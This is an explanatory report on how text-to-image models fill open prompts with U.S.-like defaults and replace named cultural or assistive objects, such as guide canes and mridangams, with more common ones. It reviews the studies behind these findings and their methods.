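# How text-to-image models replace less common objects with majority-culture ones, and how evaluators detect it

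## How an image generator turns the name of an object into a picture

A text-to-image model, or image generator, produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). When a prompt names an uncommon object, a generator sometimes draws a more common one instead.

One example is the guide cane, the long, straight, usually white cane that a blind person uses to detect obstacles. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, prompted OpenAI's generator DALL-E 2 for a guide cane and got a walking stick. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, held workshops where blind and low-vision people in the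 UK discussed generated images of guide canes. Participants objected to one that looked like a walking stick, explaining that most people who use walking sticks are sighted.

People use a guide cane to detect obstacles and a walking stick to support their weight. A guide cane's user holds it diagonally across the body, so the tip touches a kerb or a table leg before they do. The cane is therefore about five feet long and has no crook at the top, while the typical walking stick is shorter, often wooden, and has a curved handle to lean on.

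Someone who has used neither a guide cane nor a walking stick may see nothing wrong with the picture. It shows a walking stick with realistic wood grain and lighting, and in ordinary English "cane" can also mean a walking stick. To notice the error, a viewer has to know what a guide cane is for and recognize that this stick would not reach far enough ahead to be useful.

### The prompt as numbers

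An image generator computes with numbers, so the prompt first has to be converted into numbers. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "a red cube" becomes "a", "red", "cu" and "be" (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*). A neural network called the text encoder then turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Training adjusts these vectors until words with related meanings have similar ones.

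Early image generators mostly used the text half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, as their text encoder. Later ones used T5, a language model from Google, and recent ones often use large language models like those behind chatbots, as Zeng, Luo and colleagues recount in *i1* (2026). A stronger encoder helps less than one might expect. Stable Diffusion 3, a widely used open model, has two CLIP encoders and a T5. Its developers report in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) that switching off T5 did little harm for most prompts, except very detailed descriptions and requests for written text in the picture.

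Spingarn and colleagues went further and removed all context from the encoding. They replaced each token's vector with an average of its vectors from unrelated sentences in which the same word appeared at the same position. The new vectors kept each word's meaning and position but held no information about the rest of the prompt. Three current generators produced images about as well from these vectors as from the full encoding. The image model itself seems to determine how the words of a prompt fit together.

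This matters for the guide cane, whose name combines two ordinary words. "Guide" also appears in "guide dog" and "tour guide", and "cane" can refer to sugar cane, a candy cane or a walking stick. If the text encoder does little to combine the meanings of the two words, the image model must have learned from captioned pictures that together they name a particular object. This conclusion is an inference. Spingarn and colleagues excluded a set of rare-word prompts from their test because the generators often failed on them even with the full encoding.

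### From noise to picture

Most leading generators are diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes a captioned picture, adds random noise to it, and has a neural network predict what noise it added. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, made the method much cheaper by first compressing each picture into a smaller grid of numbers and doing all the work there. Write z₀ for the compressed picture and ε for the random noise. The noisy version at stage t is

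zₜ = αₜ z₀ + σₜ ε

where αₜ shrinks and σₜ grows as t rises, so that at the last stage almost nothing but noise remains. The network receives zₜ, the stage t and the encoded caption, and returns a guess at ε. Training lowers the squared difference between the guess and the true noise, averaged over a vast number of pictures, captions and stages.

To draw a new picture, the system runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise in it, removes a little, and repeats, typically a few dozen times. A second network then expands the small grid into a full-size image. The first network uses the prompt at every denoising step. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, it does this through cross-attention. For each patch of the emerging picture, the network calculates a weight for each token of the prompt, then feeds the weighted mixture of token vectors into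 that patch. Many newer designs place the text tokens and the image patches in a single sequence, where information can pass between all of them.

The system does not look up what a guide cane is at any point in this procedure. The network has learned which pictures tend to go with which captions, and the training objective rewards predictions that fit those pictures well on average. Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, point out that generators yield an image by design, even for a prompt with terms unknown to the model. A person who did not know the word might ask what it meant, but the standard generator draws something as sharply as it draws anything else.

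The image generator that OpenAI built into GPT-4o in 2025 works differently. According to heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o*, it is autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it, much as a language model produces text. Outsiders have had to guess at the details, and the newsletter Interconnects reported a best guess that a diffusion model finishes the picture. The difference matters little for this report, because autoregression and diffusion both produce a picture that is likely given the prompt, and both learn what is likely from existing pictures.

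### What the prompt leaves out

A short prompt leaves most of a picture unspecified. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "a photo of flowers", which gives no colour, petal shape or background. The model has to supply all of these from the random noise it starts with and the patterns it learned in training. Different noise produces a different picture each time, but the pictures tend to look alike because the model uses the same learned patterns.

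Zaleska and colleagues also looked for where in the network this happens. They generated many images from prompts that left an attribute open, had a separate classifier label the results, and tested which layers best predicted the label. The self-attention layers, in which parts of the picture exchange information, predicted it better than the cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt. This suggests that the model handles omitted details partly through different layers than stated ones. Their main tests concerned people's gender, age and race, so the result may not apply to objects in the same way.

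The details also settle at different times. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) trained a language model to read a generator's internal state partway through its 28 steps and answer questions about the finished image. The language model could read layout, lighting and viewpoint fairly well by step 6, but colours, textures and the finer identity of objects became readable later. A long thin object in someone's hand might therefore be fixed well before the kind of stick is. However, the paper did not test canes, and a detail the language model missed at an early step may still have been present.

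Sometimes a language model adds details to a prompt before the image model draws it. Zeng and colleagues found that a generator trained on long captions does better overall but worse on short prompts, and that having a language model expand the short prompt first recovers much of that loss. If a user types "a wedding cake", the image model receives a paragraph describing a particular wedding cake. Any assumption in the picture may then come from the language model.

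### CLIP and cosine similarity

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training) at OpenAI in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Both produce vectors of the same length, so a program can compare a picture directly with a sentence.

The training data was 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. The team searched for these pairs using 500,000 terms, based on the words that occur at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs per term. The program trains on batches of 32,768 pairs. It compares every picture in a batch with every text, which makes about a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are true pairs. It then adjusts both encoders to make the true pairs more similar and the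 rest less similar.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the vectors, so that only their directions affect the result. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the products add up to 24, each vector has length 5, and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, two at right angles score 0, and two that point in opposite directions score −1. The calculation is the same for CLIP's vectors, which have hundreds of numbers instead of two.

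A high cosine similarity between a picture and the words "guide cane" therefore means that the picture resembles, in the directions CLIP has learned, the pictures that accompanied such words on the web. How well this separates a guide cane from a walking stick depends on the training. The encoders learn to match each picture to its own caption among the others in a batch. Most of the other captions describe something unrelated, such as a football match or a kitchen, so a rough notion of "cane" is enough to pick the right one. Training pushes the two kinds of cane apart only when captions about both land in the same batch, and captions seldom mention guide canes.

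Developers have used CLIP inside image generators, to build large training datasets and to score results, according to Massiceti and colleagues. In DALL-E 2, the part that draws the picture learned from CLIP's image vectors. Dataset builders compute the cosine between the CLIP vectors of each web picture and its caption, and discard the pairs that score low. Evaluators compute the same cosine for a finished picture and its prompt, and report it as a similarity score.

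A weakness in CLIP can therefore affect the training data, the generator and the evaluation. For example, CLIP might place guide canes and walking sticks close together. A filter may then keep a photograph of a walking stick captioned "guide cane", a generator that relies on CLIP may receive nearly the same numbers for both names, and a CLIP-based score may be high even if the image shows a walking stick instead of a guide cane. Generators that use large language models as text encoders depend less on CLIP, but filters and scores that still use it have the same weakness.

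### Default and substitution

A picture may contain an unexpected object because the prompt didn't specify which object to draw, or because the prompt did specify one and the generator drew something else. Much of the confusion about the subject comes from treating these two explanations as one.

A default depiction is the version of an object that a model draws when the prompt leaves its culture, region or user open. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of "a wedding cake", which may always come out tall, tiered and white, according to one cultural template. The paper counts any attribute that the prompt does not imply as a hallucination. That is too broad to be much use by itself, because a cake has to have some colour, and no choice of colour would escape the charge. A single white cake is a perfectly good answer to the prompt. The trouble lies in the repetition,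 when picture after picture shows the same kind of cake and other kinds hardly appear. (Simonen and colleagues use the similar term "default images" for something else, near-identical pictures that the generator Midjourney returns for many unrelated prompts.)

A substitution occurs when a model draws a different, usually more common, object instead of the one the prompt names, such as a walking stick for "guide cane." The walking stick may or may not also be a hegemonic object, which is one whose form is taken as normal because a dominant group uses it.

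A picture of a wooden walking stick is a fair reading of the prompt "a cane" and at most a default, but it is a substitution error if the prompt was "a guide cane". To establish a default, an investigator needs many pictures from the same open prompt and some idea of how much variety to expect. One picture is enough to establish a substitution if someone who knows the object looks at it.

They also leave the user with different options. A user who wants another kind of wedding cake can name it, but one who typed "guide cane" has already named the object and can only try describing its parts, hoping the generator will draw it from the description instead. Both such descriptions and plain prompts can produce a hybrid depiction, a picture that mixes features of the named object with features of a more common one, such as a long white shaft with a curved wooden handle. A hybrid is harder to classify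 than a plain walking stick, and easier to miss, because it has some of the features the viewer checks for.

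## Default depictions: what is drawn when the prompt names no culture

The prompt "a photo of a kitchen" names no country, so a kitchen from anywhere satisfies it. To find out whether a model has a default, researchers generate many pictures from this neutral prompt and many from prompts that add a place, such as "a photo of a kitchen in Asia". They then measure which place's pictures the neutral ones resemble most. If the neutral pictures nearly always resemble those of one region, that region's kitchen is the model's default.

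### Household objects and three continents

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, ran an early version of this test on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They took household objects from a list other researchers had used to test object recognition. For each object, they generated 100 pictures from the neutral prompt "a photo of [object]" and 100 from each of three prompts that added "in North America", "in Asia" or "in Africa".

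They then converted every picture into a vector with CLIP and averaged the vectors of the North American, Asian, and African pictures separately, so that each continent's household objects were represented by one vector. For each neutral picture, they computed the cosine similarity to each of the three averages and recorded the nearest continent. It was North America for 100% of the backyards, 96% of the kitchens, 99% of the front doors, and 99% of the armchairs.

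These percentages show how often each continent was the closest match, but not by how much. A neutral armchair with a similarity of 0.81 to North America and 0.80 and 0.79 to the other two continents counts as North American, just as one with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 does. The test also had no average for Europe, South America or Australia, so it had to match an Italian-style armchair to one of the three continents it did include, and North America was probably the closest.

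The comparison pictures also came from the same generator, which complicates the comparison. Bianchi and colleagues found that its "in Africa" pictures relied on stereotypes of poverty. A photograph of a well-kept kitchen in Nairobi might therefore be closer to the North American average than to the African one. Some of the distance between the neutral pictures and the African ones comes from this distortion, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from a default toward America. The same prompts gave a similar pattern in OpenAI's DALL·E, but for that model Bianchi and colleagues give only sample pictures, without percentages.

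### Asking people about their own surroundings

People can compare the pictures with their own surroundings, without CLIP or generated pictures of each region. Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, recruited 540 participants in 27 countries. Each participant saw 80 pictures that DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion had made of ten common things, including houses, kitchens, roads, dresses and weddings. Half of the prompts named the participant's country and half named none. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture reflected that thing where they lived.

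For the neutral prompts, the United States had the highest average rating, 3.35, so the default that Bianchi and colleagues reported also appears in human ratings, though it is weaker than "99% of front doors" suggests. India was a close second at 3.23, ahead of Canada at 2.82, and ranked first in the DALL·E 2 results. The average over all 27 countries was 2.39.

The pictures also did not simply look Western. Greece (1.94), Japan (1.95) and Finland (2.03) had the lowest scores, while South Africa (2.74) scored slightly above the United Kingdom (2.65). Scores did not correlate with income per head (−0.03) but correlated fairly strongly with population (0.64). The sample limits what can be concluded from these results, because South Africa was the only African country, China was missing, and people in India who take paid online surveys may live in surroundings unlike those of most Indians.

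### Newer generators

Seo, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Blindspots*, repeated the comparison with five newer open models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. Their prompts covered six countries (China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States) and 36 subjects, such as "house" or "dessert". Another set of prompts named no country.

Instead of averaging all the pictures from a country, they sorted each model's pictures into clusters of similar CLIP vectors and worked out what share of a country's pictures fell into each cluster. Two countries are close if their pictures fall into the same clusters in similar proportions. The closeness score combines two quantities, the cosine C between the two lists of shares and the Jensen–Shannon divergence J, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

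h = 2C(1 − J) / (C + 1 − J)

Identical lists score 1, and lists with no cluster in common score 0. For example, if there are only two clusters, and one country's pictures split 80 to 20 between them while another's split 50 to 50, the score is about 0.9.

Averaged over the five models, the closest pair was the United States and "no country", at 0.892. China and Korea came next at 0.888, a difference well within the margin of error. The pictures from prompts that named no country thus clearly resembled the American ones, though the score leaves room for differences. The pictures for India were often close to both, which fits the high ratings that Indian participants gave in the study by Basu and colleagues.

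Seo and colleagues also measured whether pictures looked traditional or modern. For each picture, they took its similarity to a traditional prototype of the subject and subtracted its similarity to a modern one. In all five models, pictures tended to look modern when the prompt named the United States or no country. Houses and landmarks looked traditional for most countries, but often modern for the United States and for prompts with no country.

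The preprint calls this a "Global-North" default, while the version that Seo and colleagues published in 2026 calls it "U.S.-like". The later term fits the evidence better, because the study included no European country and the low ratings from Greece and Finland count against the broader label. The 0.892 score also combines results for objects, such as houses and desserts, with results for people, such as chefs and farmers, who make up 12 of the 36 subjects.

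*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) studied three commercial systems that rewrite a prompt before drawing it, and found that adding "in the United States" changed the rewritten text less than adding any other place.

### A perfect match can still be a default

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that defaults will fade as generators get better at following prompts. It uses 1,831 written scenes that each leave one attribute open, such as "a mover helping with relocation", which does not give the mover's gender. An AI model checked whether each picture matched its prompt and scored from 0 to 5 how strongly it showed a known stereotype.

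| Generator | Pictures that match the prompt | Mean stereotype score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 99.6% | 3.49 |
| Qwen-Image | 87.5% | 3.39 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 77.9% | 3.22 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 98.2% | 3.16 |

GPT Image 2, from OpenAI, matched the prompt most often and also had the highest stereotype score. Matching scores do not penalize a generator for filling in details the prompt left open, so a picture of a male mover fully matches a prompt that leaves the mover's gender unspecified. But better matching does not always come with more stereotyping. Google's Nano Banana 2 matched almost as often and had the lowest stereotype score, although it returned no picture for 21% of requests, mostly ones about race, religion and profession.

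The stereotype scores make the problem look more common than it is, because Dai and colleagues kept only scenes in which Qwen-Image already leaned toward the stereotype. Qwen-Image's average stereotype score over all 4,705 candidate scenes was 1.62.

The benchmark also contains almost nothing about objects. None of its 11 categories of bias concerns them, and profession, race and gender make up more than four-fifths of the scenes. Objects appear as props, as in a scene where a person stands near a bowl of spaghetti and the judge has to decide whether the person, not the spaghetti, looks Italian or American. The point about matching logically applies to kitchens and wedding cakes too, since their prompts also leave attributes open, but the benchmark's scores do not measure how models draw those objects.

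### Whether a default is a bias

The case for calling these defaults a bias has three premises:

1. The prompt leaves the object's culture open.
2. The pictures cluster on one region's version.
3. No defensible base rate justifies that much clustering.

As with the white wedding cakes, the complaint is that hundreds of pictures from one prompt look alike when they don't have to. The usual reply, that some default is unavoidable, is true of a single picture. A picture of a kitchen has to show a particular kitchen, which will look more like the kitchens of some places than of others. Some participants quoted in *Back to the Communities* (2025) made a similar distinction, accepting that a vague prompt needs a default but not that it should always be Western.

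A prompt that names no culture can still suggest one through its wording. "Backyard" is mainly a North American and Australian word (a British writer would say "back garden"), so the 100% for backyards is the least informative of the four figures from Bianchi and colleagues. "Kitchen" and "armchair" don't suggest a culture in this way.

Generators often don't draw the local version of an object even when the prompt is in the local language, so their defaults don't seem to be guesses about the writer's culture. An American kitchen may be a sensible guess for a prompt in English, since its writer is more likely to be American than someone who types in Turkish, but by the same reasoning a Turkish prompt should produce a Turkish kitchen. *Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two multilingual generators with prompts from 15 language regions and had AI models guess the region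 from the picture. When the prompt named both the culture and the object, the guesses were right 44% of the time for one generator and 36% for the other. When the prompt was only the noun in the local language, accuracy was much lower, and the pictures often looked culturally neutral or English-influenced.

Other results point the opposite way. *SoS* (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026) prompted seven generators in 14 languages for pictures of people from 171 named cultures. In six of the seven, at least two languages shifted the pictures strongly toward the language's own culture and away from the one named in the prompt. But *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) tested six systems and found that switching language hardly changed the social values the images showed. Neither study is mainly about objects. Together, the three studies suggest that the effect of language varies by model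 and by language, which would be unexpected if the American default were an inference about the writer.

An English prompt is also weaker evidence of where the user lives than it seems. Only about 20% of people speak English fluently, as Holtermann and colleagues note, but many others have a reason to prompt in it. The open models in *Whose Values Are Generated?* did so poorly on Thai and Hindi prompts that the study left those results out, so a Thai user of such a model gets better pictures by writing in English.

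**Do the pictures cluster on one region?** Both Bianchi and colleagues and Seo and colleagues measured resemblance with CLIP, which, like the generators, was trained on pictures from the web. If CLIP separates rich-looking rooms from poor-looking ones well but American rooms from Italian or Korean ones badly, it will exaggerate how American the pictures look when the prompt names no culture. Researchers could test this by giving CLIP real photographs of kitchens from each continent and counting how often it identifies the continent correctly. Bianchi and colleagues report no such check for their objects.

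Basu and colleagues collected their ratings from human participants rather than from CLIP, which they tried as a substitute and found inadequate. The United States came first in these ratings too, so the American default is not an artifact of CLIP. But India scored almost as high, so the ratings are stronger evidence of a lean toward the United States than of a near-total default to it.

Bianchi and colleagues argue that population doesn't justify the North American default, since most of the world's kitchens and front doors are outside North America. A defender of the default can answer that the base rate should be calculated from the generator's users, or from people who write prompts in English, because Americans make up a much larger share of those groups.

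Even when the base rate favours one culture's version of an object, always drawing that version can fail most users. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of the people who type "a kitchen" live in the United States, that another twelve countries have 5% each, and that everyone wants a kitchen like those at home. A generator that always draws an American kitchen satisfies 40% of users, more than any other fixed choice, but fails the other 60%. One that draws each country's kitchen in proportion to its users satisfies only 19%, because it often shows people another country's kitchen. So if the only goal is to please as many people as possible with one picture each, always drawing the largest group's version works best.

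Under that policy, the other 60% never get the kitchen they wanted, however many times they ask. The two sides mainly disagree about whether this is unfair or merely efficient, and more measurements will not settle that. The efficiency defence applies only to one picture for one user. It fails when someone generates a thousand kitchens for a textbook, a stock-photo library or another model's training data, because there is no single user to please and the repetition misrepresents what kitchens look like.

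On balance, the argument for bias holds for a generator's pictures as a group, but not for any single picture. A generator is biased if nearly all the kitchens it draws are American when the prompt names no culture. There is good evidence that current generators lean this way, but how far they lean is much less certain.

### What a generator could do instead

One remedy is to return a varied set of pictures. Many image tools already show several per request, and in the invented example, showing four kitchens from four countries, one of them American, would raise the chance that users see their own kind of kitchen from 40% to 55%. Participants in *Back to the Communities* suggested something like this. It is hard to do because the generator has to vary the right attribute. Bianchi and colleagues added "from diverse cultures" to prompts for people's faces, which helped for some occupations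 but not for descriptions such as "exotic". OpenAI had already made DALL·E vary skin tone when a prompt named an occupation, yet its household objects still looked North American. Dai and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts to make the pictures less stereotypical. This worked when they told the model which stereotype to avoid, but made the overall result slightly worse when they didn't.

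Another option is to use the user's location, so that a request from Japan produces a Japanese kitchen. In Basu and colleagues' study, naming the country in the prompt raised the average rating from 2.39 to 3.49, and Japan's from 1.95 to 3.55. But naming a country can also add stereotypes. In the systems Urman and colleagues studied, naming Finland added snow and birches to images for prompts about advertising and politics, and naming Egypt added pyramids. Location is also a poor guide to what a user wants to depict. A teacher in Helsinki may be preparing a lesson on Brazil, and a family that moved from Lagos to London may want a kitchen like the one they left. Country labels also don't distinguish minorities within a country, a limitation Seo and colleagues acknowledge in their own study.

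A chatbot that can call an image generator could avoid guessing by asking "Where is this kitchen?" before generating the image. Choosing what to ask is difficult, because a prompt for a kitchen also leaves open the decade, the owner's income and the colour of the tiles, and few users would want to answer ten questions to get one picture. The generator must also be able to act on the answer. Dai and colleagues found that Qwen-Image drew requested attributes of people 97% of the time when the attributes agreed with its strongest defaults, but only 54% of the time when they contradicted those defaults. Objects may be easier.

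None of these studies compares the three remedies directly. Showing a varied set of images seems the best starting point for an open prompt, because it needs no personal data and a user who dislikes one image can pick another. Asking the user is worth the interruption when they need a single picture and the place matters, as in an illustration for a story. Relying on the user's location is the weakest remedy on its own, because a wrong guess replaces one default with another and the user may never learn that the system guessed.

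## Substitution: when a named object comes out as a more common one

In substitution, the prompt names one object and the generator draws another. The remedies for a default don't fix this. Generating four pictures instead of one doesn't help if all four show walking sticks instead of the object requested, and asking where the user lives doesn't help because the prompt already names the object.

A generator can replace the named object completely, but many wrong pictures instead show a hybrid, an invented object, or the correct object with decoration that doesn't belong on it.

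### Four ways to get a named object wrong

In a full replacement, the picture shows a different real thing, with none of the features that distinguish the named object, as when DALL-E 2 drew walking sticks for "guide cane". The replacement may look nothing like the named object. When Massiceti and colleagues prompted DALL-E 2 for a Victor Reader Stream, a talking-book player for blind people, it drew books or rivers. Johnson and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 3 for "a photo of a Chundan Vallam", the long racing boat of Kerala in southern India, known in English as a snake boat. The model produced South Asian homes, people and food. It seems to have associated the name with the region but not with the boat.

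A white cane with a curved handle is a hybrid, with the colour of a guide cane and the handle of a walking stick.

For "Braille sense display", DALL-E 2 drew random patterns of dots, inventing an object that doesn't exist. Real braille groups its dots into cells, each two columns wide and three or four rows high, and a reader recognizes each cell by touch. Random dots may look like braille to a sighted person, but they can't be read as text.

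Sometimes a generator draws the right object but adds decoration that doesn't belong on it. The mridangam is a barrel-shaped drum used in South Indian classical music. People from Tamil Nadu told Johnson and colleagues that its wooden body should have no detailed patterns. OpenAI's GPT Image-1 drew many of the drum's distinctive features correctly but often covered the body with decoration.

These outcomes can be hard to tell apart. Massiceti and colleagues count the "colorful thermometers" that DALL-E 2 drew for "liquid level sensor" as fabrications, but thermometers are real and common, so these pictures could equally be full replacements. A drum drawn without the mridangam's black discs might be a flawed picture of a mridangam or a good picture of some other drum. The right label depends on how many of the named object's features appear in the picture and which features matter most to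 the people who use the object.

### DALL-E 2 and assistive objects

Massiceti and colleagues measured the problem early, though their study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested DALL-E 2, which dates from 2022. They took 20 objects from ORBIT, a collection of videos that blind and low-vision people filmed of their own belongings. Ten were assistive objects and ten were everyday ones. Each group included the five objects that CLIP recognized best and the five it recognized worst.

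Each object had two prompts, one with its name alone and one that placed it in a scene, in the form "[object] on [surface] next to [another object]". DALL-E 2 generated four pictures per prompt, or 80 for each group. Three people judged the pictures and counted a picture as correct if it contained the named object.

Only 18 of the 80 pictures of assistive objects were correct, compared with 74 of 80 for everyday objects. None of the pictures correctly showed a guide cane, electronic braille device or liquid level indicator.

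The 80 pictures in each group cover only ten objects, and pictures of the same object tend to succeed or fail together, so the test is closer to comparing ten objects with ten others than 80 pictures with 80 others. The gap is still too wide to be explained by a few unlucky choices of object. It may understate the problem with specialized devices, because the study also counts things like dog collars, which many sighted people own, as assistive objects.

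### Six objects and five newer generators

Johnson and colleagues tested newer generators on six cultural artifacts, objects that carry meaning for a community. Two were assistive devices: the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading notes in braille. The other four, from southern India, were the snake boat, the mridangam, the Pallanguzhi (a board game in which players move shells or seeds between pits), and the Kasavu saree (an off-white garment with a woven gold border).

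Each of five generators produced ten pictures of each object, 300 in all. The team judged them by hand against rubrics, which were lists of yes/no criteria developed in workshops with people who knew the objects. A picture passed only if it met every criterion.

| Object | GPT Image-1 | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Flux.1 Dev | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
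| Guide cane | 90% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Braille notetaker | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Pallanguzhi | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Mridangam | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Kasavu saree | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Of the 60 pictures each model made, 29 passed for GPT Image-1, 7 for DALL-E 3, 5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 3 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and none for Flux.1 Dev. GPT Image-1 was the newest of the five, but release date doesn't explain how the others ranked, since Flux.1 came out after DALL-E 3 and did worse.

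Each percentage for a single generator is based on ten pictures. A generator that draws an object correctly a quarter of the time would still fail all ten about 6% of the time, so a zero in the table doesn't mean the generator never succeeds. Flux.1 Dev's failure on all 60 pictures is stronger evidence.

Pass rates are also hard to compare between objects, because a picture must meet every criterion and some objects have more criteria than others. The saree has five, the guide cane seven and the snake boat ten. If a generator met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, 59% of its saree pictures would pass but only 35% of its snake boat pictures.

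### The generators did not all get the same prompt

Johnson and colleagues prompted GPT Image-1 and DALL-E 3 with only "a photo of" and the object's name, though DALL-E 3 automatically rewrites such prompts into detailed descriptions. They gave the Stable Diffusion models and Flux.1 Dev longer prompts because these models did so poorly with the name alone. For the guide cane, a blind member of the team described a collapsible, lightweight aluminium "white cane" that blind people use. For the Indian objects, the team reused DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts.

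This should have helped the weaker models, which makes GPT Image-1's lead more impressive. But some of the rewritten prompts conflicted with the rubrics, so a generator that followed them faithfully would probably fail. The paper's example for the Kasavu saree describes one "neatly folded on a rustic wooden table", while the rubric requires a saree that clearly shows its pleats and drape. Its example for the snake boat calls for intricate carvings, while the rubric requires a plain wooden bow.

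Only 24% of the sarees met the criterion about pleats and drape, and 46% of the boats had a plain bow. The language model that rewrote the prompt may have caused some of the failures on these two objects. Stable Diffusion's and Flux.1 Dev's low scores on them are therefore weaker evidence about what those models can draw than their scores on the guide cane, where the description was accurate.

### From walking sticks to curved handles

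DALL-E 2 drew walking sticks in place of guide canes. In the newer test, none of the 50 guide canes was a wooden walking stick, and all had at least some white. But 21 (42%) had a curved handle, 16 were not shaped like a long stick, 10 had decorative stripes like a candy cane, 9 were deformed and 3 had no tip.

The typical error thus seems to have changed from full replacement to a hybrid of the two objects. Part of this change is a real improvement. DALL-E 2 produced no valid guide canes, while GPT Image-1, given only the object's name, met all seven criteria in nine out of ten images, a stricter standard than the one DALL-E 2 failed.

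For the other generators, the prompt may explain much of it. Thirty of the 50 pictures came from models whose prompt described the cane as white and made of aluminium, which nearly rules out brown wood. The prompt didn't mention the length or the handle, two of the features the generators most often got wrong. The generators seem to have followed the description where it gave details and otherwise drawn something close to a walking stick. To test this, someone could add "about five feet long, with a straight handle" to the prompt and count the curved handles again.

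Describing an object's features in the prompt doesn't always make the model draw them, though. DALL-E 3's rewritten prompt for the mridangam specifies visible leather straps, but only 16 of the 50 drums had the lengthwise straps that join the two heads and keep them taut.

The rubric's wording may also understate how often the guide cane is fully replaced. Its criterion excludes only *wooden* walking sticks, so a white metal walking stick with a curved handle would meet it and fail only on the handle. Some of the 21 curved handles may belong to canes that a blind person would call walking sticks. A white walking stick is only slightly more useful than a wooden one to someone who needs the picture to show how a guide cane works.

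### How many of the failures are substitutions

A picture can fail a rubric for reasons other than showing the wrong object, so look-alike criteria measure substitution better than overall failure does. A picture fails a look-alike criterion if it resembles another object that the criterion names, and each of the six rubrics has at least one such criterion. The table gives the share of each object's 50 pictures that failed a look-alike criterion, according to the human annotator.

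| Object | What the picture must not resemble | Pictures that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | Wooden walking stick | 0% |
| Guide cane | Candy cane (decorative stripes) | 20% |
| Braille notetaker | Handheld calculator with a screen | 24% |
| Braille notetaker | Laptop with a screen | 8% |
| Braille notetaker | Pen and paper | 2% |
| Braille notetaker | Manual typewriter | 0% |
| Pallanguzhi | Another board game | 14% |
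| Kasavu saree | Tablecloth, curtain or mundu (a cloth worn around the waist) | 40% |
| Chundan Vallam | Another passenger boat | 62% |
| Mridangam | Another drum or percussion instrument | 70% |

The objects rank differently by these figures than by pass rate. No snake boat passed its rubric, but 38% did not resemble another passenger boat. All but one of the 50 pictures failed on the stern, which should end in a straight point angled slightly upward. A viewer from Kerala might recognize some of these boats and still object to them.

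The Pallanguzhi shows even more clearly how far a single criterion can lower a pass rate. Nine of the 50 pictures used cowrie shells or tamarind seeds as playing pieces, as the rubric requires, and nine pictures passed overall. A picture must meet every criterion to pass, so these were the same nine, and all 41 failures had the wrong playing pieces. Only seven pictures looked like another game, so the 18% pass rate makes substitution seem far more common for this object than it was.

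The mridangam's low pass rate mostly reflects substitution. A mridangam has a black disc in the middle of each head, which gives the drum its tone. None of the 40 pictures from DALL-E 3, Flux.1 Dev and the two Stable Diffusion models showed the disc properly, while all ten from GPT Image-1 did. The four weaker models tended to draw a generic drum. GPT Image-1 drew a mridangam and lost marks mainly for the patterns on the body.

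The braille notetakers follow a similar pattern. DALL-E 3 drew a laptop in four of its ten attempts, and Flux.1 Dev often left out the braille or the keys for writing it. GPT Image-1's six failures all had invalid braille, with dots that don't form proper cells. This error doesn't fit neatly into any of the four outcomes, because the device is right but an essential part of it is invented.

Across these objects, GPT Image-1, the strongest generator, tends to get details wrong, while weaker generators draw the wrong object. A user who receives a laptop may notice the mistake at once, but only someone who knows braille would recognize GPT Image-1's errors.

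### How much depends on the person judging

A second team member, who had not worked with the participants, labelled the same pictures. The two annotators agreed on whether a picture passed for every picture of a snake boat, for 88% to 94% of those of notetakers, board games, drums and sarees, and for only 64% of those of guide canes. Two people who each passed 40% of the canes at random would agree 52% of the time, so the 40% pass rate for canes depends heavily on who applies the rubric.

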